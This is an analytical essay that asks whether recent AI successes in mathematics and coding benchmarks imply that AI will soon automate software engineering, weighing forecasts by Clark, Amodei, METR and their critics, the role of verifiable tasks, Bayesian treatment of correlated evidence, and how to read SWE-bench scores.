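# Does a run of AI breakthroughs mean that AI will soon automate software engineering?

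## The argument and what it claims

Software engineering is the work of producing programs that other people rely on. Its core tasks are deciding what to build, then designing, writing, testing, reviewing, debugging and maintaining the code. Language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of text. Since about 2023, they have done a growing part of software engineering work. Over the same years, AI systems have also solved hard problems in mathematics and the sciences. Many people infer from these results that general-purpose AI will soon do the core tasks of software engineering too.

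Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives one of the fullest statements of this reasoning in his May 2026 essay *Import AI 455*. He combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into what he calls a "mosaic". On SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from public software projects, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On CORE-Bench, which requires a system to run the code behind a published paper and reproduce the results, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up a small training program. The speedup was 2.9-fold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Some of the results in the mosaic are weaker. When AI systems train a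 small language model further for a particular use, the best score 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for human teams.

Clark concludes from all this that there is about a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will train its own successor with no human involved. He gives 30% for 2027. Automating software engineering is one step toward that, and he thinks AI can already automate much, and perhaps all, of the engineering in AI development. He is less sure about research, because he has not yet seen AI systems produce radically new ideas.

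Clark grants that every benchmark has flaws and rests his case on the trend they share. Combining benchmarks does help when their flaws differ, because the errors partly cancel. But a computer scores every benchmark above, and if automatic scoring leaves out something that real engineering needs, all the scores err in the same direction and adding more of them doesn't correct the error. Clark also claims more than his data support when he writes, in one of his summary points, that people can trust AI systems to work alone on tasks that would take a person tens of hours. The measurement he cites, from the evaluation organisation METR, found that the best model of early 2026 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about 12 hours.

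Without the particular benchmarks, the inference has this form:

1. AI systems have succeeded in one field after another.
2. Informed people thought that each of those fields needed human skill.
3. Software engineering is work of the same kind.
4. So AI will soon automate software engineering.

The record of success is the easiest part of the argument to defend. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI systems helped to produce in ten days of November 2026, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers) and solutions to several combinatorics problems by a 16-year-old with an AI pipeline on her laptop. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, points out that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow,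 in 88 hours, only three years after announcing that its models were good at grade-school maths.

However, "AI has succeeded" can describe quite different divisions of work between people and AI. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude produced the Riemann proof over months of joint work, and Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the AI could not have done it without Alpöge's guidance. Such a success is good evidence about what an expert can do with AI, but weaker evidence about what AI can do without one, which is what matters for the future of software engineers.

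The premise about human skill mainly weakens the objection that some jobs simply need a human. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago, even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI began solving major mathematical problems. It now has, and Aaronson has no patience with people who respond by naming a new threshold. His complaint is fair, and it should make anyone cautious about raising that objection. But the poor record of predictions that AI would never do something is not enough to predict when it will.

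The argument depends mostly on the premise that software engineering is the same kind of work as the tasks behind the breakthroughs. Clark relies on this premise less than the popular version of the argument does, because much of his evidence comes from coding itself. He also concedes that mathematics and computer science could be exceptions that happen to suit AI unusually well. The way companies build and train coding systems makes it easier to see why these fields would suit AI.

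### How a language model becomes a coding agent

A language model takes in text and outputs more text, so it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. To make a coding agent, developers wrap the model in an ordinary program, called a scaffold or harness, that gives the model a list of commands. When the model outputs a command, the scaffold carries it out on a computer and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished.

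Suppose an online shop mistakenly applies each discount code twice. An engineer describes the fault to the agent. The agent searches the code for "discount", opens the two files that contain the word, finds a subtraction in each, deletes one of the subtractions and runs the shop's test suite.

A test suite is a collection of short programs that check other programs. One test might send a £100 basket through the checkout with a 10% discount code and compare the total with £90. If the total differs, the test prints an error message, the scaffold passes the message to the model, and the agent tries again. Many test suites run in minutes or less, so an agent can repeat this dozens of times while the engineer does something else. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to check, so if nobody wrote a test for gift cards, the agent can break gift cards and still pass every test.

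Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code. It shows the lines removed and added, with a short explanation. In most companies another engineer reviews the change, sometimes asks for corrections, and either merges it into the code base or rejects it. Reviewers look for problems the tests miss, such as a change that fixes a symptom but not its cause, or one that will make later changes harder.

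Automatic checks matter just as much in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score for a coding task can be whether the tests pass. For a mathematical problem, it can be whether the answer matches the known one, or whether Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts the proof. Because no person has to grade the attempts, a company can run as many as its computers allow.

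Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) that performance on such tasks is log-linear in training time. This means that each doubling of the training adds roughly the same number of points to the score, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much training as the one before.

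Software engineering, like mathematics, contains many verifiable tasks, whose results a machine can check quickly. It also contains tasks with no such check, such as deciding what to build. Patel pressed Amodei on whether training on the verifiable tasks improves performance on the rest. Patel suggested that verifiability would matter less if models generalised as people do, but that if they generalise only weakly, success on verifiable tasks might not be enough to automate software engineering. Amodei answered that substantial generalisation is already happening. He compared it with the step from GPT-1, an early OpenAI model that learned from a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other text, to GPT-2, which learned from a broad range of web text and began to handle tasks nobody had trained it for. He still had a little doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing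 a novel.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 do not settle the question. OpenAI released a large batch of them in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that they might be a real step towards general AI or might be "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" with no use beyond verifiable fields. He said OpenAI had disclosed too little about its procedure and failure rate for outsiders to tell which.

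### Supporters and doubters

Amodei, the most prominent supporter of the inference, expects AI to do coding end to end within one or two years because coding is verifiable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect AI that can do the work of a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, chiefly because METR estimated in autumn 2026 that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress. Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster at METR, reported in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative, since a new model had more than doubled the previous best task length. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, the developer who blogs as Seldo (2026) finds agents very good at writing code but mediocre at reviewing, testing and deploying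 it. He assumes this weakness is temporary, because nothing about those tasks seems to make them impossible for an agent.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the doubters' most detailed case about software. Their *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) divides the work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argues that AI has compressed the execution while people must still choose what to build and answer for what they ship. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticises the trend lines, objecting that success on half of the attempts is a low standard and that few things that double for a while keep doubling. Mukunda objects that learning gets harder the more one already knows, so it is unsafe to project progress in a straight line from school arithmetic to Millennium problems and beyond.

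Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, accepts much of the argument but doubts the date. In late 2025 Anthropic officially expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put the chance of that at about 6%, because it would require much faster progress than existing trends showed. But he thought AI at least that capable would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

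The two camps overlap more than this list suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that agents have taken over most of the execution. Amodei told Patel that even when models do every task that software engineers do today, engineers could move to higher-level work and need not lose their jobs. Much of the disagreement comes from people mistaking one claim for another, as happened with a remark Amodei made at Davos in January 2026. *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do* (Rahul M, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think… I don't know…" and then that AI might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that software engineers were "six to 12 months from being obsolete". Fortune's version left out his hedges and changed a claim about engineers' tasks into one about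 the engineers themselves.

### Five claims and how to test them

"AI will automate software engineering" can mean any of the following, and the evidence for one may say little about the next.

1. AI writes most lines of code.
2. AI completes the tasks that engineers delegate to it.
3. AI completes them without anyone reviewing the result.
4. AI runs whole projects.
5. AI replaces the engineering team.

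Amodei describes a similar series of steps, in which AI writes 90% of lines of code, then all of them, then does 90% of end-to-end tasks, then all of those, and finally demand for engineers falls by 90%. He calls the first and last steps "worlds apart". The list above adds reviewing code and running projects as separate steps, because in each one AI takes over something that a person now does.

Measuring what share of the code a company merged into its main code base in a month was generated by a model would settle the claim about lines. Only merged code should count, because agents produce a lot of code that nobody keeps. In one set of logs that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, from open-source developers who chose to share them, only 44% of agent-produced code survived into what the developers committed. The measurement also has to specify whose code is included. When Redwood Research checked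 Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, about seven months after he made it, some teams at Anthropic had reached that figure but the company as a whole apparently had not.

The claim about delegated tasks can be tested by measuring how often the agent succeeds, but the meaning of that success rate depends on which tasks are included. Engineers tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, so a high rate may reflect their good judgement. A fair test uses a random sample of everything the engineers would otherwise have done, as Redwood Research specifies in its milestones. The sample should include the chores that Amodei counts as part of the job, such as setting up computing clusters and writing memos. If reviewers merged nine in ten of the resulting pull requests without rewriting them, it would be reasonable to call the claim true for that company.

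Dropping human review is a further step. Evidence that it works would be a company that lets agents change a system its customers depend on, with no person reading the changes, and has no more outages or security faults over a year than it had with review. Some developers are trying something close to this. Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, discusses these "dark factories", named after plants so automated that they can run with the lights off, and observes that the bottleneck has moved to testing. But in the open-source logs, changes that agents wrote with little supervision introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of human-only changes. The developers in the logs volunteered their data, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

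To run a whole project, an AI system would have to start from a goal such as "fewer customers should abandon their baskets", decide what to build, release it, and keep it working for months as users complain and the surrounding software changes. People could take part as customers and as the owners who set the goal. A task can be very large without being a project in this sense. One of Redwood Research's milestones is an agent that rewrites the compiler for the programming language Rust. That is a very large job, but the existing compiler already defines what the new one must do, so the agent doesn't have to decide what to build, and the result is easy to check.

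Replacement is the hardest claim to pin down. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a test for it, or at least for something close to it. It defines an "Automated Coder" as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could pass this test and still employ every one of its engineers, because engineers and AI together produce more than AI alone. The test is also hard to translate into the length of task an agent can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

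A stricter test would be whether a company can keep a product with paying users running and improving for a year after its last engineer leaves, with nobody doing the engineering under another job title. Layoff announcements are not enough to show replacement. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had done so because of AI they had actually put to work. Someone can also accept nearly every claim weaker than replacement and still reject replacement. Seldo, for example, expects agents to take over the entire development process but thinks the profession will survive, because there is no limit to how much software people need.

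### How AI can write 90% of the code while people do the rest of the job

Suppose a team of ten engineers merges 10,000 lines of code in a month, and agents wrote 9,000 of them. The engineers chose every task, reviewed every pull request before merging it, and got up at night when the system failed. "AI writes 90% of our code" is true of this team, even though no agent ran a project and all ten engineers still work there.

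The time saved can be modest too. Let *c* be the share of an engineer's time that goes into writing code, and *s* the share of that writing that AI takes over. If the AI's part costs the engineer no time at all, the remaining work is 1 − *cs* of what it was, and the speedup is

speedup = 1 / (1 − *cs*).

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review of studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. With *s* at 90%, the formula gives a speedup of about 1.09 for developers who spend 9% of their time coding and about 2.2 for those who spend 61%. Both figures overestimate the speedup, since engineers also spend time instructing agents and reading what they produce.

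Narayanan and Kapoor describe a real case with nearly these proportions. In a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. If people wrote no more than before, agents must have produced at least 87.5% of the lines. If releases stayed the same size, a 30% rise is what we would expect if agents removed about 23% of the human work in each and left the other 77%. Greenblatt found a similar gap at Anthropic in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the committed code and employees estimated their speedup at 20% to 40%.

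Patel made the same point to Amodei with an older example, compilers, which turn human-readable code into instructions a processor can run. Compilers have produced practically all of those instructions for decades, so in a literal sense machines were already writing the software, yet the number of programmers grew.

But automating the last tenth of the code may matter more than automating the first nine tenths. An engineer who has to write one line in ten must still understand the other nine well enough to fit it in. If an agent can write that line too, it can carry on without waiting for anyone. This is why Amodei sees a big difference in productivity between AI writing 90% of the code and writing 100%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, agrees and calls this standard bottleneck theory. The gain is largest where writing code was the bottleneck.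 Elsewhere, work is then held up by review or by working out what to build.

### What counts as "soon"

Supporters' dates fall within a fairly narrow range. Amodei's remark at Davos implied a date between July 2026 and January 2027, and his "one or two years" for end-to-end coding means early 2027 to early 2028. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put his median for an Automated Coder at mid-2028, and by November the group had moved its forecast for the more demanding AI researcher milestone to 2027. Clark's 60% estimate is for the end of 2028. "Soon" can therefore mean a date from January 2027 to December 2028, provided the speaker also says which of the five claims they mean. The claims differ widely, since by Amodei's account AI already writes 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, while most people take "automate" to mean replacing the engineering team.

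Specifying a time range also separates those who doubt the timing from those who doubt the outcome. Greenblatt's ten years run to 2035, so he could be right about the timing and Amodei right about where things are going. Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree with Amodei whatever the deadline. They think people will still decide what to build and be accountable for the result even if the technical barriers fall, because companies, courts and legislatures can choose to keep it that way.

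## What successes in other fields show about software work

A success in another field is evidence about software engineering to the extent that both kinds of work require the same things of an AI system. Fields differ in how precisely the goal is stated, whether a machine can check the result, whether the system has a large amount of data or a simulator to practise on, and how much it must know about people and circumstances outside the task. The table compares eight well-known successes on these points.

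| Success | Goal | Automatic check | Data or simulator | Outside context needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (AlphaGo, 2016) | Win the game | The rules decide who won | Unlimited games against itself | None |
| Protein structure (AlphaFold 2, 2020) | Predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence | Distance from the shape measured in a laboratory | More than 100,000 measured structures | Almost none |
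| Contest programming (2022–2025) | Write a short program that does what the problem asks | The organisers' hidden tests | Thousands of past problems | None |
| Olympiad mathematics (2024–2025) | Prove a stated claim or find a number | Lean or a known answer in training; human markers for written proofs | Past problems and computer-generated ones | None |
| Navier–Stokes (2026) | Prove or refute a published conjecture | Lean | Published mathematics, numerical experiments | Research literature |
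| 3-SAT (2026) | Find a faster algorithm and prove its speed | Lean | Published research | Research literature |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (2026) | Rewrite a known proof in Lean | Lean | The human proof and a library of formal mathematics | Occasional priorities from one researcher |
| Game source code (2026) | Write source code that reproduces a finished game | Comparison with the original program | The original program | Little |

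### What the eight tasks have in common

In all eight cases the goal existed before the AI system began, and in nearly all of them a machine could check whether the system had reached it. The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether the standard equations of fluid flow ever let a smoothly moving fluid reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem has four versions, two for proving that the motion stays smooth and two for disproving it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), researchers gave the opposing versions to separate groups of agents. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, described a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, spins into an ever thinner and faster vortex. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the argument into the proof-checking language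 Lean and checking it. People still steered the work by moving agents between problems and passing useful ideas from one group to another. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

The 3-SAT result shows how narrow a check can be. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every choice takes up to 2^*n* steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, explains OpenAI's refutation. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the new algorithm takes

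2^(*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)) steps.

The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* can hold. But it shrinks very slowly. At a million variables, with logarithms to base 2 and the missing constant set to 1, it is about 0.97, so the exponent is still 97% of the one for trying every choice. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use. The proof is correct and answers the question theorists had asked, but a software team that wanted a faster solver would still have to reject the algorithm.

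Rebuilding game source code is the closest of the eight successes to ordinary programming. Players receive a game as machine instructions, and decompiling it means writing source code that compiles to those same instructions. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) reports that this used to be extremely difficult and slow, and that AI now does it so easily that a hobbyist community has closed. In *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, McClure (2026) adds that porting games to other machines has also become much easier. These are large programs, and the achievement is real. But the agent never has to work out what the game should do, because it only has to reproduce what the original does, including any bugs.

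A machine check does not guarantee success. A proof settling whether P equals NP, the central open question of theoretical computer science, would be as easy to check in Lean as the others, but AI has not found one. Checkability did, however, help people predict where AI would succeed. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) reproduces a slide from a mathematics meeting in January 2025, on which Lev Reyzin wrote "Proofs are amenable to chess techniques" and concluded that mathematicians' days were numbered. In 2022, Fortnow had judged from what AI systems could do then that they were a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. Less than five years later, they were finding the proofs themselves. Reyzin had based his prediction on a property of the task rather than on the state of the technology. One slide is weak evidence, though, since people remember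 the predictions that came true.

### Purpose-built systems and general-purpose models

AlphaGo and AlphaFold, both from Google DeepMind, each do one thing. AlphaGo takes in a board position and outputs a move. AlphaFold takes in a sequence of amino acids and outputs the positions of atoms. Neither could take a bug report as input, and DeepMind's researchers had to design a new system for each field. Only the general lesson carries over to software, which is that a neural network can learn a skill people thought needed intuition if it has a clear score and enough practice.

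Clark also compares recent AI work with AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished professional Go players in 2016. As of May 2026, he had seen no later flash of insight from AI that impressed him as much, and he counted this as weak evidence against AI creativity. AI results in mathematics that autumn have made his argument harder to defend.

AI work on olympiad mathematics moved from purpose-built systems to general-purpose ones within a year. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, was the main part of a system that reached silver-medal standard. In 2025 general-purpose language models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary English. AI work on contest programming also moved from purpose-built systems to general-purpose ones.

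A success by a general-purpose model is more direct evidence about software work, because coding agents use the same kind of model. Some mathematical work also involves writing code. In August 2026, an Anthropic staff member who was not a mathematician asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. About 60 agents ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts while producing a partial result.

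The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem resembles a software project even more. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Anthropic reports that agents running a general-purpose research model rewrote a simplified version of it in Lean in 11 days. The result has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, more than five times as many lines as the main community library of formal mathematics.

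The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively, problems that engineering managers would recognise. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which. They used the map to decide what to prove next and to work in parallel. According to a separate write-up by Anthropic, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean code apart from the one-line statement of the theorem.

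So agents can build something enormous if they have a precise goal and a good plan for reaching it. The project is weaker evidence about maintenance, because Fermat's Last Theorem will never change. A company that owned 13 million lines of business software would have to keep altering them, and would care a great deal whether anyone could understand them. However, Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human effort to formalise the same theorem, concluded that formal proofs written by AI are now robust enough to build on, which is some evidence that agents can produce maintainable work.

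### How much ten successes should move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. The new odds of the claim are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Take the claim that by the end of 2028 AI will complete nine in ten of the tasks that a company's engineers would otherwise have done. Suppose that someone starts with odds of 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. AI then solves a famous problem in another field, and this person judges the news to be 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The new odds are

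1/3 × 1.5 = 1/2,

or 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If ten such successes arrive and the person treats them as independent, the combined ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7. The odds become about 19 to 1, and the probability is 95%.

That calculation is wrong, though its arithmetic is right. Likelihood ratios can only be multiplied when the successes are independent given the claim, meaning that someone who already knew whether the claim was true could not use one success to better predict the next. These successes largely come from the same few companies, which train similar models in similar ways. OpenAI's and Anthropic's refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which appeared in the same week, are an extreme case. In *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic credits its result to an internal Claude model. Treating the two refutations as separate pieces of evidence about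 software would count nearly the same fact twice.

In a simple model, training on checkable tasks either works very well and all ten successes happen, or it doesn't and none do. Suppose the chance that it works is 90% if the claim about software is true and 60% if it is false. The first success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, as before, and raises the probability of the claim to 33%. It also shows that the training works, so the other nine successes are certain whether or not the claim is true. Each of them has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 33%.

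The truth lies somewhere between the two calculations, since a success in a new field does add a little evidence. If each of the nine later successes has a ratio of 1.05 once the earlier ones are taken into account, all ten together give a probability of about 44%. These ratios are invented for illustration, but the difference between 44% and 95% comes entirely from how one treats the connection between the successes.

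### The failures behind the list

Lists of breakthroughs also leave out most failed attempts. OpenAI's October 2026 release is unusual because the company gave the number of attempts. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) describes 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. He says that if the proofs hold up, theoretical computer science advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades, but he also notes that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it received. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number of problems at about 4,000, which makes the success rate roughly 9%.

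Clark describes an earlier effort with a lower success rate. Mathematicians directed a Gemini model at about 700 problems from Paul Erdős's collection and got 13 solutions, or 2%, one of which they considered interesting. The difference between the two rates doesn't establish a trend, because the problems and the amount of human work also differed. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt to one agent, so more effort might have solved some of the remaining problems.

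A single success can also be selected from many attempts. OpenAI tried its agents on every open Millennium Prize problem, and moved them to Navier–Stokes after they settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. The agents wrote 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) across all the problems, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed before it found its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis.

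Occasionally a reported success turns out to be false. In October 2025, senior people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved several open math problems. The Decoder reports that the announcements disappeared after mathematicians showed that the model had found existing solutions in old papers. A new formal proof can't fail in this way, but claims about what an agent did inside a company often come with no evidence that outsiders can check.

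A reported success is weaker evidence when failures go unreported. Suppose that AI can solve 1.5% of open problems if it will soon automate software engineering, and 1% if it won't. A success on one problem, chosen in advance, has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But a company that tries 400 problems will solve at least one with a probability of 99.8% in the first case and 98.2% in the second, so learning only that it solved something has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. Most of the information is in the proportion solved, which readers can't calculate unless the company also reports its failures.

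A 9% success rate is still impressive on problems that experts had failed to solve, and it is useful because Lean can check which proofs are correct, so failed attempts waste only computer time. But an engineer who receives eleven pull requests, only one of them sound, must read all eleven if there is no reliable test to identify the sound one.

### Why a shared cause may still favour the claim

Supporters of the inference can accept everything above and reply that the shared cause strengthens their case. If one general method produced all the successes, the question is how widely it applies, and each new field extends its known range. Someone in 1900 who had seen electric motors take over trams and pumps was right to expect them in lathes, because the same machine was behind each success. The ten successes may not be independent of one another, but they are still evidence that the method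 works, and companies are now working hard to apply it to software.

This is the best argument for the inference, and it succeeds for much of software work. But the method could work on many tasks and still fail on the ones that matter. An observer in 1900 who saw electric trams and predicted electric airliners would have been wrong because batteries were too heavy, and seeing more trams would not have revealed the problem.

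The successes in the table can't show whether training on verifiable tasks also improves performance on other tasks, which is what Patel asked Amodei. AI would prove more theorems and rebuild more games either way. Evidence that could answer Patel's question has to come from tasks without an automatic check. Suppose a clear success on one of those tasks is six times as likely if the claim about software is true as if it is false. Starting from odds of 1 to 3, one such success would raise the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, compared with 44% after ten successes on verifiable tasks.

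Some evidence suggests that the improvement spreads beyond verifiable tasks. The 2025 olympiad proofs were in English, and human markers graded them. In the Fermat project, agents wrote the statements of the intermediate theorems as well as the proofs. Lean can check that a proof fits its statement, but not whether the statement is a useful step, so the agents were making something like design decisions. However, they had a published proof to follow and a check at the end that would expose a bad plan, and many software projects have neither.

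### METR's comparison across fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines whether progress in different fields moves together. METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. METR ran almost no new experiments for this comparison. Instead, it took nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate human working times and estimated the horizon that best explained each model's published scores. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as on its own software tasks.

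In the first half of 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in contest programming, contest mathematics, science questions and METR's software tasks. These horizons were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require operating websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

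If AI performance grows at the same rate in two fields, the weaker field trails the stronger one by a fixed amount of time. A field that is 50 times behind needs about 5.6 doublings to reach the leader's current level. If each doubling takes four months, that is a little under two years, and METR puts computer use about two years behind. If each takes 20 months, it is more than nine years. Supporters can fairly say that a low level today is no reason to expect a low level for long. Sceptics can reply that the forecast then depends on the field's growth rate, which is unknown until someone measures it.

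METR acknowledges that its comparison covers little of the world. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train for, so METR expects them all to be easier than real tasks in the same field. It also thinks it plausible that researchers publish benchmarks in fields where progress is about to come, which would be another selection effect. Driving is the only field in the comparison that doesn't rely on a benchmark, and it improved most slowly, but one driving system isn't enough to establish a pattern. Only the computer-use benchmarks represent fields with short horizons, so the data can't show whether such fields usually catch up.

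On OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, so one weak skill can hold back performance on a whole class of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance coding jobs, the price of a job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it.

The horizon levels are out of date, since the best horizon on software tasks had reached about 12 hours by early 2026, but the spread between fields is a more lasting result. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Horizons could also vary widely within a single profession, because an engineer's week contains very different kinds of tasks. METR argues in its cross-field study that the date of automation will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated.

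### Which parts of software work have an automatic check

Much of software engineering resembles the tasks in the table. When an engineer can reproduce a bug, a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards gives a clear result. When a team translates a program into another language, the old program shows what the new one should do, much as the original game does in decompilation. Speed is also easy to measure. Clark notes that easy verification makes AI unusually well suited to writing kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations efficiently on its chips.

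Software tests are a weaker check than mathematical proofs. A Lean proof about all whole numbers covers every one of them, while a software test usually covers one example. Mathematicians also agree on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic could use a program to confirm that its one-line version matched the one in the standard library. No library specifies what a company's refund system should do when a customer returns half of a discounted order. Someone has to decide that, often after talking to the finance department.

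Other parts of the work can be checked only partially. An engineer can judge an agent's tests by planting faults in the code and counting how many the tests catch, but this doesn't show whether the tests cover what customers care about. Security testing is also a partial check, since it can prove that a weakness exists but not that there is none, even after a thousand failed attacks.

Design and maintenance work can be evaluated, but only after a long delay. A poor design may pass every test on the day an agent writes it and cause trouble only a year later, when a simple change takes three weeks. A company can learn from such outcomes, but it can't collect millions of them overnight, as it can with games of Go or attempts at a proof. Experiments on live systems are also slow, and failures drive customers away.

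Deciding what to build is the part of software work that is hardest to check automatically. An online shop can show two versions of its checkout page to different customers and measure which sells more. This automates one comparison, but the shop's staff still have to decide which versions to try and whether more sales this month justify more complaints later. Code review also depends partly on this kind of judgment. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of test results alone.

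The breakthroughs are therefore strong evidence that agents will complete more of the delegated tasks that come with good tests, which can be very large. They are much weaker evidence that agents will work without review or run whole projects, because both depend on design, maintenance and product decisions that have no close counterpart in the table.

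## How to read scores on coding benchmarks

The first score Clark cites comes from SWE-bench, one of the most widely used tests of AI on software work. Each task gives the AI system a real issue (a fault report or feature request) to resolve, and automated tests check the change it makes. The score is the percentage of tasks in which every test passes. How much we can learn about engineering from a score of 93.9% depends on what the tasks require and how well the tests check the results.

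### One task from issue to result

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from Python code. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The report included code to reproduce the fault and pointed to the lines that seemed responsible.

The AI system gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood just before the developers fixed the fault. Projects in the benchmark average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code. The system doesn't see the developers' fix or the tests that came with it.

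The system in this example was SWE-Llama, which Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks. They made the search easier by giving it the files that the real fix changed, and it edited the right function. The developers' fix applies the new format only when the setting is on, but SWE-Llama's change applied it every time. It therefore failed a hidden test that produces documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. SWE-Llama got no credit for the task, even though its change addressed the case the user had complained about.

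This was a fair result, because the change would have altered the output for everyone who had the setting off. Every task has at least one test that fails before the developers' fix and passes after it. Most also have dozens of tests that passed before the fix and must still pass, to catch changes that break something else.

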